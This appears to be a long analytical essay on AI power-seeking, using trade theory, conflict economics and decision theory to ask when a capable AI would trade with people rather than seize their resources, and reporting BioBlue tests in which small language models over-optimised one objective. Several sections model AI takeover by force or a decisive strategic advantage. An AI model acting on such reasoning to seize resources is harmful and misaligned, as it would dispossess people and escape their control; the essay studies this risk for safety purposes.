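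### When the AI is better at everything

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can make either 12 chips or 6 units of energy, while a group of people can make either 2 chips or 4 units of energy. The AI is better at making both, but it gives up 2 chips for each unit of energy it makes, while the people give up only half a chip. The people therefore have a comparative advantage in energy, meaning that they give up less of the other good to make it.

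Suppose the AI needs 4 units of energy an hour and each unit trades for one chip. The AI would give up 8 chips to make the energy itself, but only 4 to buy it. The people also gain, because an hour spent producing energy now gets them 4 chips instead of 2.

The AI could also seize the 4 units by force. It would then keep the 4 chips it would have traded for them, so seizure is better than trade only if it uses up less than 4 chips' worth of resources an hour. That total must include weapons, guards, and the energy the AI loses when people who expect to be robbed stop working.

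But the AI might take the means of production instead of the product. Suppose the people work at a site that the AI could run as productively as its own. The table shows how many chips the AI has left each hour after getting the energy it needs.

| Plan | Chips left |
|---|---|
| Make the energy | 4 |
| Buy the energy | 8 |
| Seize the energy | 12, minus the cost of seizing it |
| Take over the site | 16, minus the cost of taking it |

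Taking over the site beats trade if doing so uses resources worth less than 8 chips an hour. Comparative advantage describes how the two sides should use what each controls, assuming that each keeps control of it. It therefore gives much better protection to skills that only their owner can use than to land and machinery.

Greater capability makes trade less attractive compared with taking over the site. If the AI becomes a hundred times as productive at both tasks, it still saves 4 chips by buying its energy, but it can now make 4 chips in 12 seconds. If dealing with people takes longer than that, it does better making the energy itself. Taking over the site would now bring in almost 1,200 extra chips an hour. What people can produce limits the gain from trade, but the gain from taking their land and machinery grows as the AI becomes able to do more with them.

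Trade can also end without violence. If the AI improves only at making energy, until it can make 24 units an hour, it gives up half a chip for each unit, just as the people do, and neither side gains from trading. Similarly, Cheng, Sachs and Yang find in *An Inframarginal Analysis of the Ricardian Model* that, among three countries, one that has no comparative advantage over the other two, or that is costly to trade with, may be excluded from trade.

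### Comparing whole plans

The AI that buys its energy spends all its time on chips, which is a corner solution. It would have to give up 2 chips to make a unit of energy but only 1 to buy it, and it has no reason to make the two amounts equal. Yang and Ng (1998), in *Specialization and Division of Labor*, survey a method for such problems called inframarginal analysis, which they trace to a 1962 paper by James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine. The analyst uses ordinary marginal reasoning to find the best quantities within each corner solution, then compares the corners' total payoffs.

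The large number of possible corner solutions makes the agent's best choice hard to find. For each good, an agent decides how much to make for itself, how much to sell and how much to buy, and any of these can be zero. With three goods, that gives 512 combinations of zero and positive amounts. Yang and Ng use a theorem to rule out most of them. If specialising raises productivity and trade has a cost, an agent never buys a good that it also makes or sells, and never sells more than one good. Only 10 of the 512 combinations meet these conditions, and the interior solution, in which the agent makes, sells and buys some of every good, is never the best.

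In a simple example, each agent has one unit of labour and can make two goods. Its output of each good is the square of the labour it spends on that good. Its payoff is the product of the amounts it consumes, so it needs both goods. It receives only a fraction $k$ of anything it buys, because transport, haggling and fraud use up the rest.

A self-sufficient agent does best to split its labour evenly. It gets a quarter of a unit of each good, for a payoff of $1/16$. A specialist makes one whole unit, keeps half and swaps the other half with a specialist in the other good. It receives $k/2$, for a payoff of

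$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{k}{2} = \frac{k}{4}.$$

Specialising is therefore better when $k$ is above 0.25. The agent buys nothing at $k = 0.24$ but sells half of what it makes at $k = 0.26$. If nothing is lost in exchange, a specialised agent gets four times the payoff of a self-sufficient one from the same labour.

An agent that takes small steps would never discover the gain from specialising. Suppose $k$ is 0.9 and a self-sufficient agent moves 1% of its labour into one good and sells 0.01 units of that good. Its payoff falls from 0.0625 to 0.0623, although complete specialisation would raise it to 0.225. The first small trade lowers the payoff for any $k$ below 1, because the agent incurs the losses of exchange before it has specialised enough to benefit.

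So an AI system may make everything for itself because $k$ is low rather than because it wants independence. The trust problem from the discussion of deals also lowers $k$, since a system that expects people to break half their promises expects to lose half of what it buys. Courts that enforced contracts with AI systems would raise $k$, and on this model a system's behaviour could change abruptly once $k$ passed the threshold.

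It is less clear whether people would gain much from such trade. *Trade Pattern and Economic Development when Endogenous and Exogenous Comparative Advantages Coexist* (Sachs, Yang and Zhang, 1999) analyses two countries that lose different fractions of their goods in exchange. As these losses fall, the world jumps from self-sufficiency to partial and then to complete specialisation. At the middle stage, some people in the country that loses more sell abroad while others remain self-sufficient. The self-sufficient ones would start selling if it paid any better, which keeps the price down, so all the gains from trade go to the other country. People who trade with a much better organised AI economy could likewise end up neither better nor worse off than before.

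### Cooperation as a convergent means

Some writers argue that if nearly every goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources, it also gives the agent a reason to get along with those who can supply them. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Hall suggested in 2007 that powerful systems would behave ethically to gain from trade and comparative advantage, and Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals, so intelligent systems must become ethical.

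This argument has considerable merit. Whatever its goals, an agent that others can help or hinder does better if they trust it, and it can't easily keep their trust while robbing them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent in their model trades only as long as trade yields more than force. They accept that trading may be the easiest way for the agent to get resources from people if it isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But an agent with a decisive strategic advantage and no preferences about what happened to people would rearrange the places where they live for its own purposes.

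This is the comparison from the chip example, and it is correct. It refutes Waser's "must", because an agent that cooperates only for the proceeds will stop when it can get more another way. But it doesn't show how often force is the better option. Their model can't settle that, because it includes other agents only by assuming that the agent can predict the results of its actions. People in the model don't arm themselves, form alliances or refuse to trade with a known thief.

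### When nobody arms

Economists of conflict study agents that can either produce things or take them from each other. In the standard model, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out in detail, each side divides its resources between arms and production, and its share of the combined output depends on how heavily it arms compared with its rival. (The share can also be read as its chance of winning everything.)

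Suppose two sides have 100 units each, and each unit that goes into production yields one unit of output. If neither arms, they produce 200 and get 100 each. Let $s$ be the amount by which the first unit of arms raises a side's share. That unit gains the side $200s$, and costs it half a unit of output, since it would have kept only half of what it produced. Staying unarmed can therefore be best for both only if

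$$200\,s \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This is the earlier condition for abstention, and whether it holds depends on how arms turn into shares.

In the most common version of the model, shares depend on the *ratio* of arms, so a side with a single rifle takes everything if the other has none. The first small amount of arms then has an unlimited return, which means total disarmament is never an equilibrium. In the simplest case, where a side's share of the output equals its share of the arms, both sides spend half their resources on arms, combined output falls to 100, and each gets 50. Both would be better off unarmed, but neither can trust the other to stay unarmed.

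In another version, shares depend on the *difference* in arms:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(G_1 - G_2)}},$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two sides' arms and $a$ measures how effective arms are. At equal arms the slope is $a/4$, so nobody arms if $a$ is at most 0.01. At that value, a side that spends 10 units on arms against an unarmed rival raises its share from 50% to 52.5%, but output falls to 190, and it ends up with 99.7 instead of 100. At $a = 0.02$ it would get 104.5, and the peace would fail.

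Peace without arms or law is therefore possible when a small advantage in arms wins little. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, Skaperdas (1992) argues more generally that conflict isn't inevitable even if the parties meet only once. He adds that one agent can dominate another even when they cooperate, so a peaceful arrangement between AI systems and people needn't be equal.

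### Comparative advantage in fighting

In the ratio version of these contests, the more productive side tends to lose. Suppose an AI gets 4 units of output from each unit of resources and people get 1, with 100 units of resources on each side. Each unit of resources put into arms then reduces the AI's output by 4 units, but the people's by only 1. In equilibrium the people build twice as many arms as the AI and end up with two-thirds of the total output. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that each side is exploiting its comparative advantage, and the less productive side's advantage is in fighting.

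The difference version gives a related result. With the same gap in productivity, the AI has a reason to arm first only if $a$ is above 0.016, while the people have one if $a$ is above 0.004. With a hundredfold gap, the thresholds are about 0.02 and 0.0002. The people's threshold falls because a more productive AI economy gives them more to take.

This shouldn't reassure us, because the calculation assumes that a unit of arms is equally effective for both sides. If the AI is also four times as good at using arms, the ratio version gives an even split, and if its advantage in fighting is greater than its advantage in producing, the AI gets more than half. Knowing that an AI is better than people at everything is therefore not enough to predict whether it would choose trade or force. We would also need to know where its lead is largest, which may differ between a system built to write software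 and one built for war.

*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) studies contestants who seize and defend resources with no authority above them. In its model, a balance in which everyone both fights and produces can last only if returns to fighting effort diminish strongly and incomes stay above the minimum for survival. To see why diminishing returns matter, suppose that doubling one side's arms relative to the other's multiplies its relative share by $2^m$, and that each side builds its arms from the share it holds. A side that devotes twice as large a fraction of its resources to arms as the other ends up with $2^{m/(1-m)}$ times the other's resources, which is twice as much at $m = 0.5$ and 512 times as much at $m = 0.9$. Once $m$ reaches 1, no such balance exists, and one side ends up with everything.

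*The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) reaches the opposite conclusion for groups whose members decide separately how hard to fight. In that case, the mixture of fighting and producing remains stable even when fighting is highly decisive, though it becomes easier to upset. This is plausibly because each member would rather leave the fighting to the others, so the group fights less. If so, this reluctance may limit conflict among people, but it wouldn't restrain copies of a single AI system that all want the same result.

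### Patience and permanent victory

Repeated trade is the usual remedy for mistrust. An agent that robs its trading partner loses future gains from trade, so the more it cares about the future, the less likely it should be to steal.

Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, show that this reverses if the winner of a conflict can eliminate its rival for good. Suppose two parties share 100 units a year evenly, and one could permanently eliminate the other by spending 300 units. It would recover those units in six years from the extra 50 a year, so it would keep the peace if it cared only about the next five years, but not if it cared about the next hundred. In their full model, as patience approaches its maximum, open conflict with extremely heavy arming becomes unavoidable. If the loser eventually recovers, moderately patient parties can keep the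 peace for a time or even permanently, provided that elimination takes enough resources.

A far-sighted AI would value its reputation, as some hope, but only while it expected to keep dealing with people who could respond to its actions. A decisive strategic advantage would give it a chance to end those dealings, and a patient system would gain the most from taking that chance.

An agent committed to trade can still have a reason to accumulate power. Both sides gain from the energy trade at any price between half a chip and 2 chips, and threats can affect where in that range they settle. Garfinkel and Skaperdas stress that parties who never fight may still arm in order to bargain. If a credible threat moved the price from 1 chip to a half, the AI would save 2 chips an hour, so it would be willing to spend up to that much on the threat. They also find that when the traded resource is in dispute,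 opening trade can cause so much extra arming that both sides end up worse off than they would have been without trade.

### An AI that declines to create a power-seeker

Gans argues that an AI might be confined to trade by its own caution. In his first two propositions, the AI was either strong enough from the start to seize resources or could buy strength. His third makes two further assumptions about where strength comes from:

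- An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals.
- Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in accumulating power.

Suppose people switch on a paperclip maker that has no power. To seize resources, it must first create a specialist whose goal is power. The specialist will become stronger than the paperclip maker, have different goals, and want its resources. The paperclip maker therefore faces the same control problem that people face with AI. It expects to end up with no paperclips if it creates the specialist, rather than the some it would make otherwise. By Proposition 3, only a power-seeking AI will switch on another power-seeker.

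The paperclip maker can, however, safely create a researcher that looks for better ways to make paperclips, because the researcher has no power and the maker can withhold resources from it. The researcher won't create a power-seeker either, for the same reason its maker won't. Gans concludes that such AIs would get all their resources through voluntary trade, and that their existence couldn't make people worse off.

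The last step needs more argument even if the proposition is right. Voluntary trade benefits its participants but can hurt others. If an AI bids up the price of electricity, the power company gains and a household with an electric heater loses.

The first assumption is also stronger than it looks. Gans bases it on the division of labour, which gives a good reason to think that specialists learn faster. But specialists with different skills can share the same goal. A paperclip maker could train one copy of itself in finance and another in computer security. If both copies still wanted paperclips, neither would have a reason to turn on the original. The paperclip maker could also accumulate power slowly without any specialist, which might be enough, though Gans's assumption rules this out.

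As for the second assumption, power and research are hard to separate. Gans's example of a research task is finding a way to turn wood products into metal for paperclips, and his example of power accumulation is attacking buildings and converting them. A machine that can turn wood into metal already has much of the ability it needs to convert a wooden house.

### If the AI can align its successor

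Proposition 3 also depends on the specialist being certain to betray the paperclip maker that builds it. Suppose instead that the specialist might be faithful, in which case it would bring the paperclip maker 1,000 units, while an unfaithful one would leave it with nothing. Trade would bring it 10 units. This is the same gamble as in the discussion of Sharadin, so building the specialist is better than trading only if the chance of faithfulness is above 1% when the paperclip maker's payoff is proportional to its resources, or above about 35% when the payoff is logarithmic. If 10 units meet its goal completely, building the specialist is never better than trading.

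The AI's restraint therefore comes partly from the shape of its payoff and partly from its poor understanding of alignment. Gans considers whether the AI could give the specialist the goal of handing over resources. He answers that the specialist could never be sure it had finished, so it might keep accumulating power with resources that its maker wanted for paperclips. This is Bostrom's argument about the million paperclips, applied to the specialist instead of its maker. On this argument the specialist would waste some resources, but if it wasted half of the 1,000 units and handed over the rest, its maker would still have fifty times what trade provides.

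Gans accepts that the control problem returns if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal, and he leaves open whether it can. The danger is that people fail to align the first AI, but that AI succeeds in aligning the second. This could easily happen, because people want many things that are hard to specify, whereas a paperclip maker has a simple goal and may be able to copy it directly. Published alignment research could also help it. The protection Gans describes is strongest while neither people nor AIs can control a system more powerful than themselves.

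### Fewer resources, or more money?

Even a peaceful specialist might want a lot of resources. Whether trade reduces its total demand depends on its goal. In the chip example, trade halves the number of chips needed to get a unit of energy, from 2 to 1. An agent that needs exactly 4 units then spends 4 chips instead of 8. But suppose another agent's payoff from $x$ units of energy is $10\ln(1+x)$ chips, and enough energy is for sale. Without trade, this agent would make 4 units. With trade, it buys 9, and its spending rises from 8 chips to 9.

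Like a better technology, trade lets an agent with a satiable goal achieve it with fewer resources, and gives an agent with an open-ended goal a reason to expand.

Specialists also depend on their suppliers. Yang and Ng describe models in which the risk of failure compounds as the division of labour grows. If an AI needs 50 different inputs and each has a 99% chance of arriving on time, there is only about a 60% chance that all of them do. With two independent suppliers for each input, that chance rises to about 99.5%. An agent that specialises to save resources will therefore use some of the savings to protect itself against supply failures, with measures such as backup suppliers, a warehouse of spare parts or stronger contracts.

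The larger change is in which resources agents want. A self-sufficient paperclip maker wants zinc and a self-sufficient calculator of pi doesn't, but if both specialise and sell their services, both want money. Yang and Ng report a result by Jeff Borland and Xiaokai Yang that specialisation is necessary but not sufficient for money to emerge. Chains of production must also become so long that trading partners can no longer simply swap goods, for example because a chip maker that needs zinc can't count on finding a zinc miner who needs chips.

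Specialisation therefore weakens the case for convergence on particular materials and strengthens it for money and other general claims on what people produce. An AI can earn money without taking anything from anyone, so wanting money is less alarming than wanting matter or land. Money also gives its owner a stake in other people's survival, because it is worthless once they stop producing. But an AI can spend its money on land, power stations and computers, and each purchase reduces that stake.

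## Whether chance and a mix of goals smooth out lumpy payoffs

Marginal reasoning fails most clearly at thresholds when an agent has one goal and must use exactly the resources it holds. But most agents can also bet their resources, save them, borrow more or divide them among many projects. A defender of marginal reasoning can argue that, with these options, it still works for most lumpy payoffs. Economists have debated this since the 1940s, mostly to explain why people buy lottery tickets.

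### A fair bet

Take again the goal that pays 100 once the agent has 10 units and nothing until then. An agent holding 5 units gets nothing by standing still. If someone offers it a fair double-or-nothing bet, it has a 50% chance of reaching 10 units, which is worth 50 on average. With a single unit, it can take a fair bet at longer odds, with a 10% chance of winning ten. In general, a stake of $x$ units buys a chance of $x/10$, so the expected payoff is

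$$\min(10x, 100).$$

This payoff is concave. Each unit up to the tenth adds 10, so each of those ten units is worth buying at a price of 6, and none is at 10.1. An agent that compares complete plans would make the same choices without betting, but betting lets an agent find them in small steps.

The same method works for other payoff curves. An agent can bet between two amounts to reach any point on the straight line that joins them on its payoff curve. The best it can do with fair bets is the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the original. For the payoff $16x^2/(3+x^2)$, the envelope is a straight line with a slope of 4.62 up to 1.73 units, and then the original curve. At a cost of 2 per unit, the best amount is still 3, but zero no longer satisfies the KKT conditions, so an agent that tests only small steps doesn't stop there.

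The payoff $x^2$ is harder to smooth. If the largest prize on offer is $M$ units, an agent can stake one unit on a $1/M$ chance of winning it, for an average payoff of $M^2/M = M$. The agent therefore prefers the longest odds available, and the value of a unit depends on how large a prize it can find. If prizes have no limit, there is no envelope.

Betting also doesn't lead the agent to choose a moderate amount. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so the best amount still lies at one end. The agent with the threshold at 10 takes ten units at a price of 9.9 and none at 10.1, just as it did without bets.

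### Why a cautious person might buy a lottery ticket

In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage tried to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They proposed that the payoff from wealth is concave at first, then convex, then concave again. The concave stretches make people willing to pay to avoid a large loss, and the convex stretch makes a small chance of a large gain attractive. Appelbaum and Katz (1981), in *Market Constraints as a Rationale for the Friedman-Savage Utility Function*, criticized this as ad hoc, since one can explain any behaviour by assuming suitable tastes.

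Ng (1965), in *Why do People Buy Lottery Tickets?*, argued that the convex stretch can arise because people can't buy some things in fractions. The idea was then forgotten, and another economist worked it out again in a note called *indivisibilities and lotteries* before learning that Ng had already published it.

Crossley, Low and Smith (2016), in *Do consumers gamble to convexify?*, build a small model of this idea. A person can buy a fair lottery ticket before dividing their money between ordinary spending, which has diminishing returns, and one indivisible good. People with much less money than the good's price neither gamble nor buy it, while people with much more buy it without gambling. Only people in between buy a ticket, and they buy the good if they win.

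A similar example shows why the poorest agents don't gamble. Suppose $x$ units in ordinary use are worth $10\ln(1+x)$, and a machine that uses up 10 units adds 20. If any fair bet is available, the agent should gamble when it has between 4 and 14 units, and the best bet leaves it with either 4 or 14. With 9 units, it gets 23.0 from ordinary use and 26.1 on average from the best bet. An agent with 3 units shouldn't gamble, because each unit adds more value in ordinary use than the average of 2 it would add through a bet on the machine. An agent whose only goal is the machine has no ordinary use for its resources, so it gambles however little it has.

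Some evidence suggests that people behave like this. Crossley and colleagues used a British household survey to compare lottery wins with other windfalls, mainly inheritances. Among households that probably couldn't borrow easily, a lottery win raised purchases of durable goods five times as much as another windfall of the same size. Among the other households, the source of the money made no difference. They don't suggest that people gamble mainly to buy durable goods, but the result fits the prediction that some players are close to being able to afford something large.

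### Saving and borrowing instead

The contrast between the two groups of households bears on an objection that Bailey, Olson and Wonnacott raised in 1980. They argued that people with access to credit don't need to gamble to cross a threshold, because they can save or borrow instead, without the risk.

Suppose an agent receives 5 units a year for two years and can attempt the 10-unit goal once each year. If it bets each year's income, it succeeds once on average, for an expected total payoff of 100. If it saves the first year's income, it succeeds once for certain, which gives the same expected payoff without the risk.

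Saving doesn't always remove the reason to gamble. With an income of 6 units a year, an agent can save enough for one success but has 2 units left over, which are useless unless it bets them. In *Can expected utility theory explain gambling?*, Hartley and Farrell (2002) showed that when the interest rate matches the rate at which people discount the future, people with nonconcave payoffs still want to gamble at all but a finite set of incomes. In the two-year example, the exceptions are 0, 5 and 10.

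Leftovers matter less over a longer period. An agent that gets 6 units a year can save what it doesn't use and succeed exactly six times in ten years without gambling. *Intertemporal Substitution and Gambling for Long-Lived Agents* (Farrell and Hartley, 2000) found that, for people with an infinite horizon, borrowing and lending are at least as good as fair gambling if the two rates match, and strictly better if every available gamble is unfair. If the rates differ, gambling can be worthwhile, but never in more than one period.

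An impatient agent that can't borrow may do best by gambling. In the example with 5 units a year, suppose a payoff next year counts for only 90% as much as one today and savings earn nothing. Saving is then worth 90, and betting each year is worth 95. Borrowing the missing 5 units without interest would be worth the full 100, because the agent would succeed immediately.

Appelbaum and Katz point out that poor access to credit can also create lumpy payoffs. People with more wealth can offer collateral and spread the fixed costs of investing over a larger sum, so their rate of return may rise with their wealth. Suppose an agent is risk-averse, with a payoff equal to the square root of its final wealth, and it can triple its money only by investing at least 100. If it has 50, keeping the money gives it a payoff of 7.07. Making a fair double-or-nothing bet and investing any winnings gives it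 8.66 on average, and it would accept even an unfair bet with a 41% chance of winning. An AI system that nobody will lend to may be in the same position, whatever attitude to risk its designers gave it.

Bailey, Olson and Wonnacott's objection is a sound argument against gambling, but it does not support abstaining from acquisition. An agent that saves for its goal still values the sixth unit and keeps acquiring until it has ten, though more slowly and safely than an agent that gambles.

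### Randomising between plans

Tarsney's theorems about power might seem to build this smoothing in, because they allow an agent to choose its actions at random, with any probabilities it likes. This makes the set of lotteries available to the agent convex, meaning that any mixture of two lotteries in the set is also in the set. Tarsney needs convexity to prove that more options are strictly convergent, because the proof separates a convex set from a point outside it.

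An agent can randomize only among plans it can already carry out. If its machine needs 10 units to run, an agent with 5 units can toss a coin to decide between two ways of using them, but the machine will fail to run either way. With 0 to 9 units, the agent's set of lotteries contains only the one in which the machine never runs. With 10 units, the set contains lotteries with every probability of success from 0 to 1. Both sets are convex, yet the payoff from resources jumps from 0 to 100 at the tenth unit. Convexity in Tarsney's framework therefore implies nothing about whether returns to physical resources diminish.

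Chance can smooth out lumpy payoffs when the agent can bet with someone or something outside itself. In his decision trees, such a bet would appear as a chance event that the agent can stake batteries on. If fair bets are available, an agent with 5 batteries can have any chance of success up to 50%, and one with 6 can have any chance up to 60%. The sixth battery, which added no options before, now adds some. This helps fill the gap between resources and options in the power-seeking theorems, but only where such bets exist.

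### Many lumpy projects

An agent with many separate projects can have a nearly smooth payoff without gambling or borrowing. Suppose it has 200 projects, each of which needs 10 units of resources and yields 100 only when complete. With 1,005 units, it completes 100 projects for a payoff of 10,000 and has 5 units left over. If half a project yielded half the payoff, it would get 10,050, so lumpiness reduces its payoff by 50, or about 0.5%. With 25 units, the loss would also be 50, but that would be a fifth of the 250 it could otherwise have had.

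The Shapley–Folkman theorem generalizes this. Each project can be described by the combinations of resource use and payoff that it allows. A lumpy project here allows only two, $(0, 0)$ and $(10, 100)$, while a smoothed version would allow every point on the line between them. A total is the sum of one combination from each project. By the theorem, any total that the smoothed projects can reach is also reachable with all but a few of the projects left lumpy. However many projects there are, the number of exceptions is at most the number of quantities in each combination, which is two here and would be three if the projects also needed a second resource.

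Starr's encyclopedia entry *Shapley–Folkman theorem* bounds the error. If every set of combinations fits in a ball of radius $L$, then some achievable total lies within $L\sqrt{n}$ of any smoothed one, where $n$ is the number of quantities or the number of sets, whichever is smaller. The error per project therefore shrinks towards zero as projects are added.

Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman worked this out in private correspondence, and Starr published it in 1969 in a study of markets whose buyers have lumpy preferences. In such a market there may be no price at which demand equals supply. Suppose 1,005 units are available for the 200 projects. Every project is worth funding at a price below 10, and no project is worth funding at a price above 10. At exactly 10, funding a project is as good as not funding it, so demand can be 1,000 or 1,010 units but never 1,005. Starr showed that in a large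 market these mismatches stay small enough that prices can still nearly balance supply and demand.

In optimisation theory, the corresponding quantity is the duality gap, the difference between the best payoff that appears possible from prices and the best one available. It is 50 in the example. *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem* (2017) credits Aubin and Ekeland with showing in 1976 that the gap becomes negligible as the number of terms grows, as long as the terms' nonconvexity has a common bound and the number of shared constraints doesn't grow too. Bounds of this kind also depend on how many constraints bind, so a resource the agent has plenty of doesn't add to the error. *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024) notes that the classical proof shows that a good solution exists but not how to find it.

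Dey and Xu (2026) prove in *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems* that when projects' payoffs are smooth but not concave, the total error goes to zero under mild conditions, instead of merely ceasing to grow. This happens because the agent can spread any leftover resources thinly over the projects it has already funded. With many projects that each pay $16x^2/(3+x^2)$, the loss from nonconvexity is 0.59 when the agent has 2.5 units to divide, about 0.03 when it has 10, and about 0.005 when it has 100.

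Unlike betting, a mix of projects can also make moderate amounts of resources optimal again. Suppose an agent has 100 projects that each need 10 units and return 100, 99, 98 and so on down to 1. At a price of 5.95 per unit, it funds the 41 projects that return at least 60. At 5.45 it funds 46, so its demand rises from 410 units to 460, even though each project is all-or-nothing. The marginal return falls as the agent works down its list, so its total payoff is concave for practical purposes.

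This smoothing depends on the projects having different payoffs per unit. If they were identical, the agent would fund all of them just below one price and none just above it. The same applies to a population of AI systems. If a thousand systems had different lumpy goals, their total demand for computing would rise gradually as the price fell, even if each system's demand jumped at some point, whereas the demand of a thousand copies of one system would jump all at once.

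### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Agents rarely know exactly how much a goal will require. If an agent doesn't know the threshold and success is worth 100, its expected payoff from $x$ units is $100\,F(x)$, where $F(x)$ is the probability that $x$ units are enough. The expected payoff has no jump, because each unit adds a little to the chance of success.

The agent's beliefs about the threshold determine whether the result is concave. The table compares four beliefs, all with an average threshold of 10 units, at a price of 6 per unit. The agent decides how much to buy before it finds out whether it has enough.

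| Belief about the threshold | Value of the first small amount, per unit | Best amount | Expected net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Probably near 10 (bell curve, standard deviation 2) | Almost 0 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 20, all equally likely | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Low values most likely (exponential) | 10 | 5.1 | 9.4 |

The expected payoff is concave if higher thresholds are never more likely than lower ones, as in the last two rows. Marginal reasoning then works from the first unit. A bell-curve belief about the threshold only rounds off the step. Two amounts then satisfy the first-order condition, 6.9 and 13.1, and the lower one is a local minimum of the expected payoff. An agent with this belief also buys more than it expects to need, as a margin of safety.

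Uncertainty about the agent's future resources can also smooth out lumpy payoffs. Crossley and colleagues observe that income shocks people can't insure against partly substitute for a lottery. An agent with 5 units that might lose them or gain 5 more through luck already has a chance of reaching 10, so it has less reason to bet.

The result changes if the agent can buy one unit at a time and see whether it has succeeded. In the third row, it should now start buying, even though the first unit costs 6 and its immediate chance of success is worth only 5, because on average it will need 10 units, at a cost of 60, for a payoff of 100. After each failure, it has less reason to stop. After 15 failures, for example, the threshold must lie in the last five units, so success is only 2.5 units away on average. With the belief in the last row, every further unit is worth 10 however many have failed,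 so the agent keeps buying until it succeeds, with a 5% chance of needing more than 30 units. It can therefore take far more than anyone expected, itself included, even though every purchase was the right decision.

### Where the smoothing fails

A mix of goals doesn't help if one prize is far larger than the rest. If the agent has the 200 small projects and another that needs 900 units and pays 100,000, then with 899 units it can complete 89 small projects for 8,900, and one more unit raises its payoff to 100,000. The bound in the Shapley–Folkman theorem still holds, but the radius $L$ is now too large for the bound to be useful. If fair bets are available, an agent with 450 units should stake them all on the large prize, for an average payoff of 50,000, instead of collecting 4,500 from small projects. A decisive strategic advantage would be such a prize, so an agent with thousands of modest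 goals may still behave as if it had a single lumpy one, provided that dominance would serve them all.

Correlation between projects matters when the total itself has a threshold. Suppose an agent runs 100 projects, each with a 50% chance of success, and needs at least 40 successes. If the outcomes are independent, it has a 98% chance of getting them. If all the projects rely on the same untested technology and succeed or fail together, the chance is 50%, the same as if the agent had put all its resources into one such project.

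The projects also smooth the payoff only if the agent can concentrate its resources on some of them. Suppose each project needs 10 units, and the agent has put 5 into each of five projects and can't take them back. It gets no payoff, though the same 25 units could have completed two projects. Saving can also fail when an opportunity is temporary, because a rival may take it before the agent reaches 10 units.

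To smooth out a lumpy payoff by betting, an agent needs someone who will bet with it on reasonable terms. Suppose lottery tickets return only 80% of their price on average. The first unit, if spent on tickets, then buys about an 8% chance of ten units, so it is worth about 8. At a price of 9 per unit, an agent that considered only the first unit would buy nothing, although buying all ten would gain it 10. Marginal reasoning is wrong again at every price between 8 and 10.

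### Risk in place of restraint

Smoothing makes the marginal test work again, but it removes the reassuring conclusion that scarcity can lead an agent to take nothing. In the section on thresholds, the agent that needed 10 units took none at a price of 6 per unit if only 9 were available. With fair bets, it buys all 9 and stakes them on a 90% chance of getting the 10 it needs, for an expected gain of 36.

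An attempt to seize resources is also a gamble, and an agent below its threshold may accept very poor odds. Suppose the agent with 5 units can try to take another 5 by force but will lose everything if it fails. If it has no other options, keeping its 5 units is worth nothing to it, so it should make the attempt at any chance of success above zero. Diminishing returns to results wouldn't deter it, as in Wei Dai's example of a winner-takes-all war.

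An agent has less reason to use force when it has better alternatives. If it can also take a fair bet, it should use force only when its chance of success is above 50%. If it can save for a year and be sure of succeeding, and it values next year's payoff at 90% of today's, force has to work more than 90% of the time. If someone lends it the missing 5 units without interest, force would have to be certain to work to be as good. Bailey, Olson and Wonnacott thought credit would keep people away from lotteries, and it could keep some AI systems away from theft for the same reason. But credit works only for thresholds that people are willing to help an agent reach, and nobody would knowingly lend a system the last few units it needed for a decisive advantage over them.

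## Evidence from AI systems on how payoffs depend on resources

Whether an agent saves, gambles, trades or steals depends on its payoff function, and the examples so far have simply assumed one. For a real AI system, the payoff from resources has two parts. The technology, $g(x)$, is how much the system can get done with an amount $x$ of resources. The goal, $u$, is how much the system values getting that much done. With the cost $C(x)$, the net payoff is

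$$f(x) = u(g(x)) - C(x).$$

A threshold in the technology makes the payoff jump even if the goal has diminishing returns, as in Wei Dai's winner-takes-all war. An experiment that measures only one of the three parts therefore can't establish how many resources a system would take.

### Two targets at once

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models respect goals that have limits. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024 that are far weaker than current ones. At each step, the model chose an amount and then read the new state and its reward. There were four tasks:

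- Keep one quantity near a target while random changes push it away.
- Keep two independent quantities near their targets.
- Divide a limited harvest between two objectives, each with diminishing returns.
- Harvest a renewable food supply without damaging its growth.

Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt, making 80 runs in total. Both models mostly succeeded at the task with a single target. In the food supply task, one model harvested too little and the other too much, though neither exhausted the supply. They did worse on the two tasks with two objectives. They often chose sensibly at first but then began increasing one quantity without limit while neglecting the other, and they usually didn't recover.

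| Task | Model | Runaway began | State at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Step 31 | One quantity 10,978 above its target |
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Step 42 | One quantity 227 above its target |
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Step 67 | One quantity 131 above its target |
| Two harvests | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Step 11 | Totals of 1,076 and 154 |
| Two harvests, with a hint to balance them | GPT-4o mini | Step 6 | Totals of 125 and 1,105 |

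If the payoffs in the fourth run had been logarithmic, another unit for the neglected harvest would have been worth seven times as much as another unit for the other harvest. Omohundro's balance principle holds in this task, and the model violated it for 90 steps.

These runs are selected examples, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rate. In a longer account, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averaging the runs would hide the failures, because they start at different steps and can favour either objective. That is a good reason not to average the curves, but one could still count the failed runs.

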